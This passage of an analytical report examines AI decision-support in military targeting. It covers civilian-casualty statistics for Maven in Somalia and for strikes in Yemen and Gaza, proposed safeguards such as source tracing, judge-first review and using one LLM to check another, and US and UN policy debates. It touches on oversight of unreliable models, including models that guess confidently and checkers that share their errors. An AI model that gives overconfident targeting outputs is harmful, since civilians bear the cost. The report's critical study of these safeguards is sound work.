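Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because American forces attacked more often. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher rate accounts for about 19. The rate rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. There were about nine such strikes before and at least 31 after, but they were no deadlier on average, with roughly 2.8 deaths each before and 2.5 after.

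Chance alone could explain the rise in the share of harmful strikes. If 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and 31 of 153 in the second, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. A study would need nearly 700 strikes in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from one in seven to one in five.

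Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a few incidents can account for most of the deaths. The Pentagon attributed the 153 civilian deaths it acknowledged in Yemen in 2025 to three operations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and the deaths at the Minab school alone raise that day's average by about 0.16 deaths per target.

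Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. Shabibi accepts this, and writes that drawing significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

### Which deaths the counts include

"At least 79" is the lowest figure in the reports that Airwars collected, not a count of confirmed deaths. Airwars grades a report as "fair" if it has two or more credible sources and military action in the area was likely or confirmed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives at least 91 deaths since 2007 in cases graded fair or confirmed by US forces, and at least 244 in all alleged cases. The two periods in the comparison total 104 deaths in only four years, so some of those deaths must come from weaker reports unless Airwars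 has since upgraded many old cases.

Other organisations counted far fewer civilian casualties. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose figures appear in Airwars' *Somalia*, recorded between 2 and 11 civilian deaths from 45 air and drone strikes in 2018. New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) found no reports of civilian casualties in the first 50 strikes of 2019. But internal documents obtained for The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) show that US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which carries out the strikes, had logged seven reports for the first half of 2019. These alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

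AFRICOM's public count was lower still, at two deaths since 2007. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), the command argued that al-Shabaab invents casualties, uses old or doctored footage and pressures local people into making false claims. Such claims would inflate a count based on local reports. But AFRICOM had little means of telling which claims were true. Researchers found that it had assessed 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. AFRICOM announced that a strike near El Buur in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists", and admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead.

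The comparison could also change depending on whether ground raids are counted. In August 2017, local elders accused Somali troops and their American advisers of killing about ten civilians on farms at Bariire. In January 2018, a raid by American-backed forces reportedly killed five children and a teacher at an Islamic school. If the Airwars figures leave out both events, adding them gives 0.54 deaths per attack before Maven and 0.55 after, so the difference almost disappears. If the figures already include both, removing them gives 0.24 before and 0.48 after, so the rate doubles.

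A civilian count also leaves out misidentified friendly forces. According to Shabibi, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 of their members in September 2016, before Maven.

Reporting can also change over time. When Airwars took over the Bureau's data, it began to include all American actions, and its total of acknowledged attacks since 2007 was 40 per cent higher than the Bureau's. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warns that Airwars' broad criteria help find hidden strikes but make it harder to compare periods. Between 2022 and 2023, the strikes Airwars listed rose from 20 to 47, while those the United States acknowledged rose from 13 to 15. Many of the others may have been Turkish or Somali. This example is from several years after Maven arrived, so it does not show how large the error was in 2018 and 2019.

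### Looser rules in Somalia and Yemen

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for deciding whom to target "changed dramatically", and that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it previously would not have. Bot Mutiny relays that the administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used private contractors more.

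Strikes in Somalia began to rise before Maven could have had any effect. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) gives New America's yearly counts as 13 in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Strikes nearly tripled in 2017, when Maven was present for a month at most, and rose by 24 per cent in 2018, its first full year.

The new rules could also explain the higher share of strikes that harmed civilians. Suppose that 30 of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the old rules and two of them harmed civilians, while the other 34 took place under the new rules and seven of them harmed civilians. In total, nine of the 64 strikes, or one in seven, would have harmed civilians. If the 153 later strikes harmed civilians at the same rate as those 34, about 31 would have done so, which is more than one in five. These invented figures match both published shares without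 any effect from Maven. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017 with the months after December, because the looser rules applied in both periods, but the earlier period contains only a few dozen strikes.

Maven may also have been too unreliable to make much difference either way. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to strikes in Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. If it contributed to 30 of them and doubled the chance of harm in each, the average chance of harm across all 153 would rise by only about a fifth.

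Yemen is further evidence that policy can matter more than technology. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air raids there, counted at least 238 civilians killed in 339 American strikes between 15 March and 6 May 2025. The previous campaign, under President Biden, killed 21 in a year. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden and was willing to bomb more densely populated areas. By these figures, civilian deaths per strike rose roughly four- to sixfold. The arrival of AI does not explain the increase, because US Central Command was already using Maven's computer vision in February 2024, during the Biden campaign.

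In Yemen, the death rate per strike also depends heavily on whose count is used. The 2025 campaign killed 0.70 civilians per strike by the Yemen Data Project's count and 0.45 by the Pentagon's count of 153. The gap between these rates is nearly twice the difference between the two periods in Somalia.

### Civilian shares of deaths in Gaza

In 2025 +972 Magazine used the Israeli army's internal list of militants to estimate that at least 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. The calculation subtracts the fighters the army listed by name as dead from the total death toll and counts everyone else as a civilian. The resulting share is too high if the army killed fighters whose names it never learned, and too low if it listed civilians as fighters or if the toll leaves out civilians whose bodies are still under rubble.

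Even an exact share would not show how often software such as Lavender chose the wrong person. Suppose that each strike kills one intended target and *k* other people, all of them civilians, and that the intended target really is a fighter with probability *p*. Then

civilian share = 1 − p / (1 + k)

If every intended target is a fighter and each strike also kills five civilian relatives or neighbours, civilians make up 83 per cent of the dead. The share is the same if only half the intended targets are fighters and each strike kills two civilians besides the target. An army that identifies every target correctly but accepts many bystander deaths can therefore have the same civilian share as one that misidentifies half its targets.

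The figure also includes deaths from attacks that did not involve Lavender or the Gospel, and the Israeli military has not published a breakdown. A comparison with earlier wars in Gaza would have the same problem as in Somalia, because Israel changed its targeting rules as well as its tools. It reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a senior Hamas operative from one to 15. Lauren Spink, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, suggested that this further increased civilian casualties. The high civilian share counts against any claim that the campaign as a whole was precise, but it does not show whether fewer civilians would have died without AI.

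### The case that AI reduces harm

Supporters of military AI argue that algorithms limit civilian deaths by making decisions more precise, Manson writes in a book extract in Breaking Defense (2026). Their most detailed example is a Palantir tool that searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites. It always checks the global no-strike list, and commanders can add other data and require several checks during planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date. They propose adding phone locations, recent photographs, social media posts and reports from aid groups, and using AI to search material that staff have no time to read. The engineers don't specify generative AI, but it would suit this task.

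Such a tool could prevent some known kinds of mistake. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviews thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find what caused the harm. In one incident, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the location with other records might have caught the error. The benefit depends on how common such errors are. If they caused 30 per cent of harmful strikes and the program caught half of them, harmful strikes would fall by 15 per cent.

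The figures advocates offer are about speed. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, said planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster checks could meet such a standard sooner. He also argues that delay leads to deaths, and asks how many people died because the rules prevented an early strike on the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. But he says commanders in Afghanistan were held back by policy, not by a lack of intelligence or technology. That is a reason to expect changes in the rules to affect casualties more than new software does. Neither he nor Palantir's engineers give casualty rates with and without the tools. In its reply to Shabibi, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, Palantir calls Maven critical to "the protection of civilians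 in the case of war" but gives no figures.

In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official publicly linked the strikes to Maven. Airwars reports that they killed up to three civilians, one of whom the Pentagon has acknowledged. That is at most 0.04 civilian deaths per target, far below the rate in Somalia. But the enemy, the terrain and the kinds of target were different, so this comparison isolates Maven's effect no better than the Somali one does.

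Both sides also have to say whether they mean deaths per strike or total deaths. Suppose AI cuts deaths per strike from 0.40 to 0.32 but lets a military carry out 200 strikes instead of 100. Total deaths then rise from 40 to 64. Shabibi notes that an increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's aims of finding more targets and working faster. Spink believes AI could help militaries reduce civilian casualties, but sees a tension between its speed and thoroughly checking who is near a target.

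The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* also argues that AI widens the range of people and objects that armies treat as lawful targets. This can make official counts of civilian deaths too low. If a strike kills four civilians and software links two of them to a militia through their phone contacts, the military may record only two civilian deaths.

### The data needed for an answer

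For each strike, researchers would need a record of which components contributed and what each one did, including the prompts and outputs of any LLM. They would also need records of targets that staff considered and rejected, because a list of strikes doesn't include the bad strikes that a tool prevented.

They would also need comparable strikes without the component, under the same rules and against similar targets in similarly populated areas. Armies rarely introduce a system everywhere on the same day, which makes a useful comparison possible. If base A receives it and base B does not, the estimated effect is

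(harm rate at A after − harm rate at A before) − (harm rate at B after − harm rate at B before)

Suppose looser rules apply at both bases, and the share of harmful strikes rises from 14 to 20 per cent at A and from 13 to 19 per cent at B. Both shares rise by six percentage points, so the estimated effect of the system is zero, although a before-and-after study of A alone would have attributed the rise there to the system. The method works only if the two bases would have changed in the same way without the system. It also needs many strikes. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 200 strikes with the system and 200 without, and detecting a fall from 20 to 17 per cent takes about 2,600 of each.

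Finally, people outside the chain of command would have to establish who died. They would need access to both witnesses and the military's video, and would need to be unaware of which strikes had used AI. For Somalia, even the official information has become more limited. *US Announces a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

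## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

No one can yet tell from strike records whether AI makes misidentification more or less common, so each safeguard needs its own tests. Militaries and their suppliers have published very few of these tests. Most of the proposed safeguards would plausibly work, but no one has published a count of how many false targets they stop.

### Searching for evidence against a target

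Most of the work in a targeting pipeline supports an attack. After a site is listed, people and software add coordinates, a weapon and a justification, but looking for evidence that would remove the site is seldom anyone's main task. A disqualifying-evidence check uses software to search for anything that conflicts with the site's label, such as a newer photograph or a business listing, and shows the conflict to a person before approval. This addresses outdated entries like the one at Minab.

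Palantir reportedly added such a check to Maven after Minab. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the check had already caught some anomalies. That account is the only public evidence, and the article does not say how many anomalies there were, whether any concerned a civilian site, or what the check missed.

A check can miss evidence stored in records it cannot access. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was in a system with no link to the main database, so a check confined to the target file would not have found it.

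An imperfect check can also make staff less careful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and reviewers who read every file catch ten of them, leaving ten on the list. A new check then flags 12 of the 20. If reviewers reject those 12 and keep reading the other files as before, they catch half of the remaining eight, and four stay on the list. If they stop reading unflagged files, eight stay. If the check flags only eight and reviewers rely on it, 12 stay, two more than without the check. The risk is realistic, since some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence even before this check existed.

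### Maps, no-strike lists and recent pictures

No-strike lists and maps of civilian sites protect only the places recorded on them. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches such data around a proposed target, and its users choose the radius. Suppose a city has two schools or clinics per square kilometre, scattered at random. A 100-metre search would flag about 6 per cent of targets, and a 500-metre search about 79 per cent. The shorter search would miss a clinic 150 metres away, while the longer one would raise so many alerts that staff may start to ignore them.

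An optional AI tool can also look for civilians who are only passing through the area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Users confirm or reject each detection, which removes false ones but lets a hurried user discard a true one. The magazine describes a demonstration but gives no test results.

The Pentagon told Congress that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. To measure accuracy, the exercise would have needed a full list of the real civilian sites, so that evaluators could count how many the staff found.

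Comparing old and new satellite pictures can reveal that a site has changed. Before Minab, staff could ask for such a comparison if they noticed an anomaly. Running it automatically on every fixed target would mean it no longer depended on someone noticing an anomaly, but the older picture has to date from when an analyst last verified how the site was used. Comparing pictures from January and February 2026 would have shown nothing wrong at Minab, because the school's walls had been complete since 2017.

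A simpler rule, which needs no AI, could stop software from proposing any site whose classification nobody has verified in, say, two years. It would also have excluded the seed shed, which had changed use without changing appearance.

### Recognising protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. Just Security's legal analysis *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It argues that these emblems appear to be missing from the training data, although outsiders cannot inspect classified datasets.

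The gap matters because aid workers can look like soldiers to a detector. They travel in organised convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use a lot of communications equipment and stay in contact with armed groups to arrange safe passage. The analysis proposes pass/fail tests, which an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. It also recommends that regional commanders certify that each system can handle the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area.

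Such a test would have to be large, because a system that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still fail about 1 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Results from clear daylight would not carry over to other conditions. With half-metre pixels, a two-metre cross on a roof is four pixels wide, and an infrared camera may not show it if the paint is as warm as the roof.

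Armed groups can misuse emblems, although the law forbids it. According to the analysis, such misuse does not remove the attacker's duty to protect civilians. A cautiously designed system would therefore withhold the recommendation and alert a person, who could look for signs of misuse. Most homes, schools and shops carry no emblem, so the absence of one should never count as evidence that a site is military.

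### Source tracing and corroboration

Source tracing links every claim in a summary to the recording, report or picture behind it, with its date and origin. It addresses claims that no source supports and cases in which one informant's story appears in three documents. An analyst reading that Sami has "resumed work with the group" could play the call and hear the word that the transcript dropped.

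A link does not prove a claim, because a model can attach a genuine link to a sentence that the source contradicts. Random spot checks are also weak. If one of 20 links does not support its claim, an analyst who opens three at random has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. It is better to start with the claims that, if false, would mean the site or person no longer qualifies as a target.

Tracing also makes it practical to require corroboration. Software can count origins instead of documents, so that three reports from one informant count once. The second source must still be right when the first is wrong, like the coastal radar that was unaffected by the interference with the *Noor*'s position. The rule has a military disadvantage, because a second source that recognises 90 per cent of fighters leaves one in ten unconfirmed.

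No published test shows how much either practice reduces false targets. The closest evidence is the Israeli officer's account of the exam list, where he found the mistake by checking the spreadsheet behind the students' profiles. His account shows that analysts can catch an error when they have access to the source, but not how often they check it.

### Allowing a system to decline

Guessing is a problem when an image or recording is too poor to support an answer. A system that can decline to answer passes such cases to a person. Two numbers describe its performance: the share of cases it answers and the error rate among those answers.

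A model might identify 1,000 sites and get 150 wrong. If it withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and 100 of those are wrong, then 50 of the remaining 800 are wrong, or about 6 per cent. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about 30 of the 200 withheld answers will be wrong, and the error rate will stay at about 15 per cent. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence would have withheld very few answers.

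Common tests reward language models for guessing, as OpenAI researchers acknowledged in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), but Pentagon contracts may now discourage it. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes October 2026 guidance that calls for LLMs to prioritize factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have 15 business days, or about three weeks, to answer a notice about a faulty output. At the reported pace of 1,000 targets a day in Iran, the military would process about 21,000 targets in that time.

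The guidance may not apply to targeting software. The White House memo behind it does not cover national security systems, and it is unclear from press reports how the Pentagon will treat those systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

Letting a model decline to answer helps only if someone has time to review the cases it declines. If staff take a missing answer to mean there is no objection, a site the model could not identify may move forward as a target with less scrutiny than one it labelled.

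### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In experiments on automation bias, many people gave up a correct answer when a machine gave a different one. In judge-first review, the analyst examines the original evidence and records a decision before seeing the software's.

Suppose the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, their errors are independent, and each site is either military or civilian. Out of 100 files, both are wrong on two and they disagree on 26, which go to a second analyst. If the first analyst sees the software's recommendation beforehand and accepts half of the mistakes he would otherwise have caught, they agree on the wrong answer in six files. Having the analyst judge first therefore cuts unnoticed errors from six to two, but requires 26 extra reviews.

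The evidence for this in military work is indirect, because it comes from the experiment on planning meals. Targeting also differs from meal planning in that an analyst who receives a file already knows that somebody suspects the site. Mixing in sites that nobody has flagged would weaken that clue. The analyst would also have to start from pictures and recordings rather than an LLM's summary, which can reveal the verdict.

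### Using one LLM to check another

An LLM can check another model's work across far more files than a person could read, but its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If the first model makes 100 errors, a checker that independently catches 90 per cent of them leaves ten. If the checker shares 60 of those errors and catches 90 per cent of the other 40, it leaves 64.

Models can make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on similar text, or trained one on the other's output, as happened with several speech recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts. They can also make the same mistake because they share a faulty input. If the transcript of Sami's call is missing the word *ma*, a second LLM that compares the summary with the transcript will find that they match, even if it comes from a different company.

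The checker needs evidence that the first model did not use, such as the audio, a current map or a separate database. For simple questions, ordinary software may be more reliable. For example, a program that compares dates will always flag an entry that is five years old. Evaluators can measure how much two models' errors overlap by planting known mistakes and counting how many both models miss. Reports on Palantir's new check do not say whether it uses an LLM, or what evidence it uses that earlier steps did not.

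### What an adequate test would measure

Even good results for each safeguard would not establish how a headquarters performs with all of them. Shoker and Dorsey write that companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, and that the law of war is not part of the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. In an adequate test, real staff would work with the real software and chain of command, at wartime speed and in a place unlike the training data. Civilians would be present, and a separate team would try to deceive the system. Evaluators would hide cases like these among ordinary files:

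| Planted case | Safeguard under test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A depot that became a school five years ago | Disqualifying-evidence and imagery checks | Approvals of the school |
| An ambulance with a small or dirty emblem | Emblem recognition | Recommendations to strike it |
| A phone call with a mistranslated word | Source tracing | Analysts who open the recording |
| Three reports from one informant | Corroboration | Files that treat them as separate sources |
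| A picture too poor to show what someone is carrying | Declining to answer | Confident answers |
| A wrong recommendation in a routine file | Judge-first review | Analysts who give up a correct decision |

The test also needs a comparison group that works without the software or the safeguard, and a count of the real targets that each group wrongly rejects. Showing that a safeguard cuts approvals of false targets from 10 to 5 per cent would take about 430 false targets in each group. False targets should be rare among the files, because staff who know that half the targets are false will check more carefully than they would in war.

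When a model is replaced, the system that uses it has to be tested again. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath in June 2026 that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows for strikes in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Claude was also reportedly in use then, so a test of either model alone would not have covered the system staff were using.

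### US rules and testing capacity

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, was issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires legal reviews and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but has no equivalent rules for software that recommends targets to people. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to such software, including systems for developing targets and choosing munitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. US law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News.

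The Pentagon also has a 2021 memo, which officials describe as guidance, that sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but the answers show that monitoring is not a settled part of every programme.

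Staffing has fallen behind the number of systems. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, leaving one person for every 100 AI projects. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, alongside the wider cuts to civilian-harm teams.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut by about half, saying that some of the office's functions were redundant. The office supervises realistic trials of major systems and reports to Congress. The armed services have their own test agencies, so the cut mainly reduced independent supervision of trials. But *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes this same office for the emblem tests.

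Several proposals in Congress would set stricter requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow an exception to its limits on autonomous weapons only if a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. A system that met this standard could still make more errors in total, because it can examine many more people than the operators can.

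As of July 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require realistic testing, training in questioning AI outputs, and a record of failures. The House version would also create an incident reporting programme. Neither chamber's proposals specify how much time a reviewer needs, and none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before an AI system is deployed.

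The two chambers negotiate a joint text, and Congress usually votes on it in December or January. Democrats take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so a delay could change who writes the final rules. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that, as of July 2026, the United States also had no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

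### The call for a moratorium and the replies

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on states using AI of any kind, including generative models, as the basis for choosing targets. The moratorium would last until states ensure that their systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, do not use unreliable data, and work at a speed and scale that people can follow.

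The legal argument for testing is that an attacker has to anticipate the effects of an attack in order to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and an army that has not adequately tested a system cannot anticipate those effects. Simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how AI behaves, and data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that speeds up its own targeting cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks.

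Hegseth has responded that "humans make decisions" and that AI is "not making lethal decisions". On that account, AI may not be the "basis" for targeting, and a moratorium could change little unless states first define "basis". A system that ranks 1,000 sites for people to approve might or might not count as one. He has also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

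A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company gives a trained targeting officer tools to make decisions "with better data", and that the decision should remain with a human. The article also includes an example of when an army might drop such checks. David Deptula, a retired general who supports these tools, said he would not use them to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, when he would expect thousands of targets a day. An anonymous Pentagon official replied that speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

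AI developers make limited claims about reliability. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, although the company was already supplying Claude for intelligence work. OpenAI says its models help inform decisions but do not make them alone. Its own tests found high rates of false answers in two of its 2025 models. Shoker and Dorsey object that such limits on autonomous weapons set a low standard and distract from decision support, where the companies' models are already in use.

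Some critics prefer reform to a pause. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree on which judgements must remain human and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed. Küsters and Conradie argue that unless other states accept commitments that outsiders can verify, limits on Western armies would burden those armies without bringing the humanitarian benefits.

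No public test of a whole targeting team supports the claim that people will catch the AI's errors. Nor does any test show that a moratorium would reduce civilian deaths, and analysts also misidentify civilians without AI, as they did in Kabul. Human Rights Watch's legal argument for a moratorium does not depend on comparing civilian deaths with and without AI, because it puts the burden of proof on the army that wants to use the system. But the moratorium would also stop armies from using AI to search for evidence against a target if that search became part of the basis for the decision.

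### UN talks

The UN has discussed decision support, but its negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern a different kind of system, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing.

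On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, 163 states backed a resolution on the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

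Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven or Lavender as their users describe them, because a person formally approves each target. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a report with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls for binding international rules on military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems. States are not negotiating such rules in the Geneva weapons talks.
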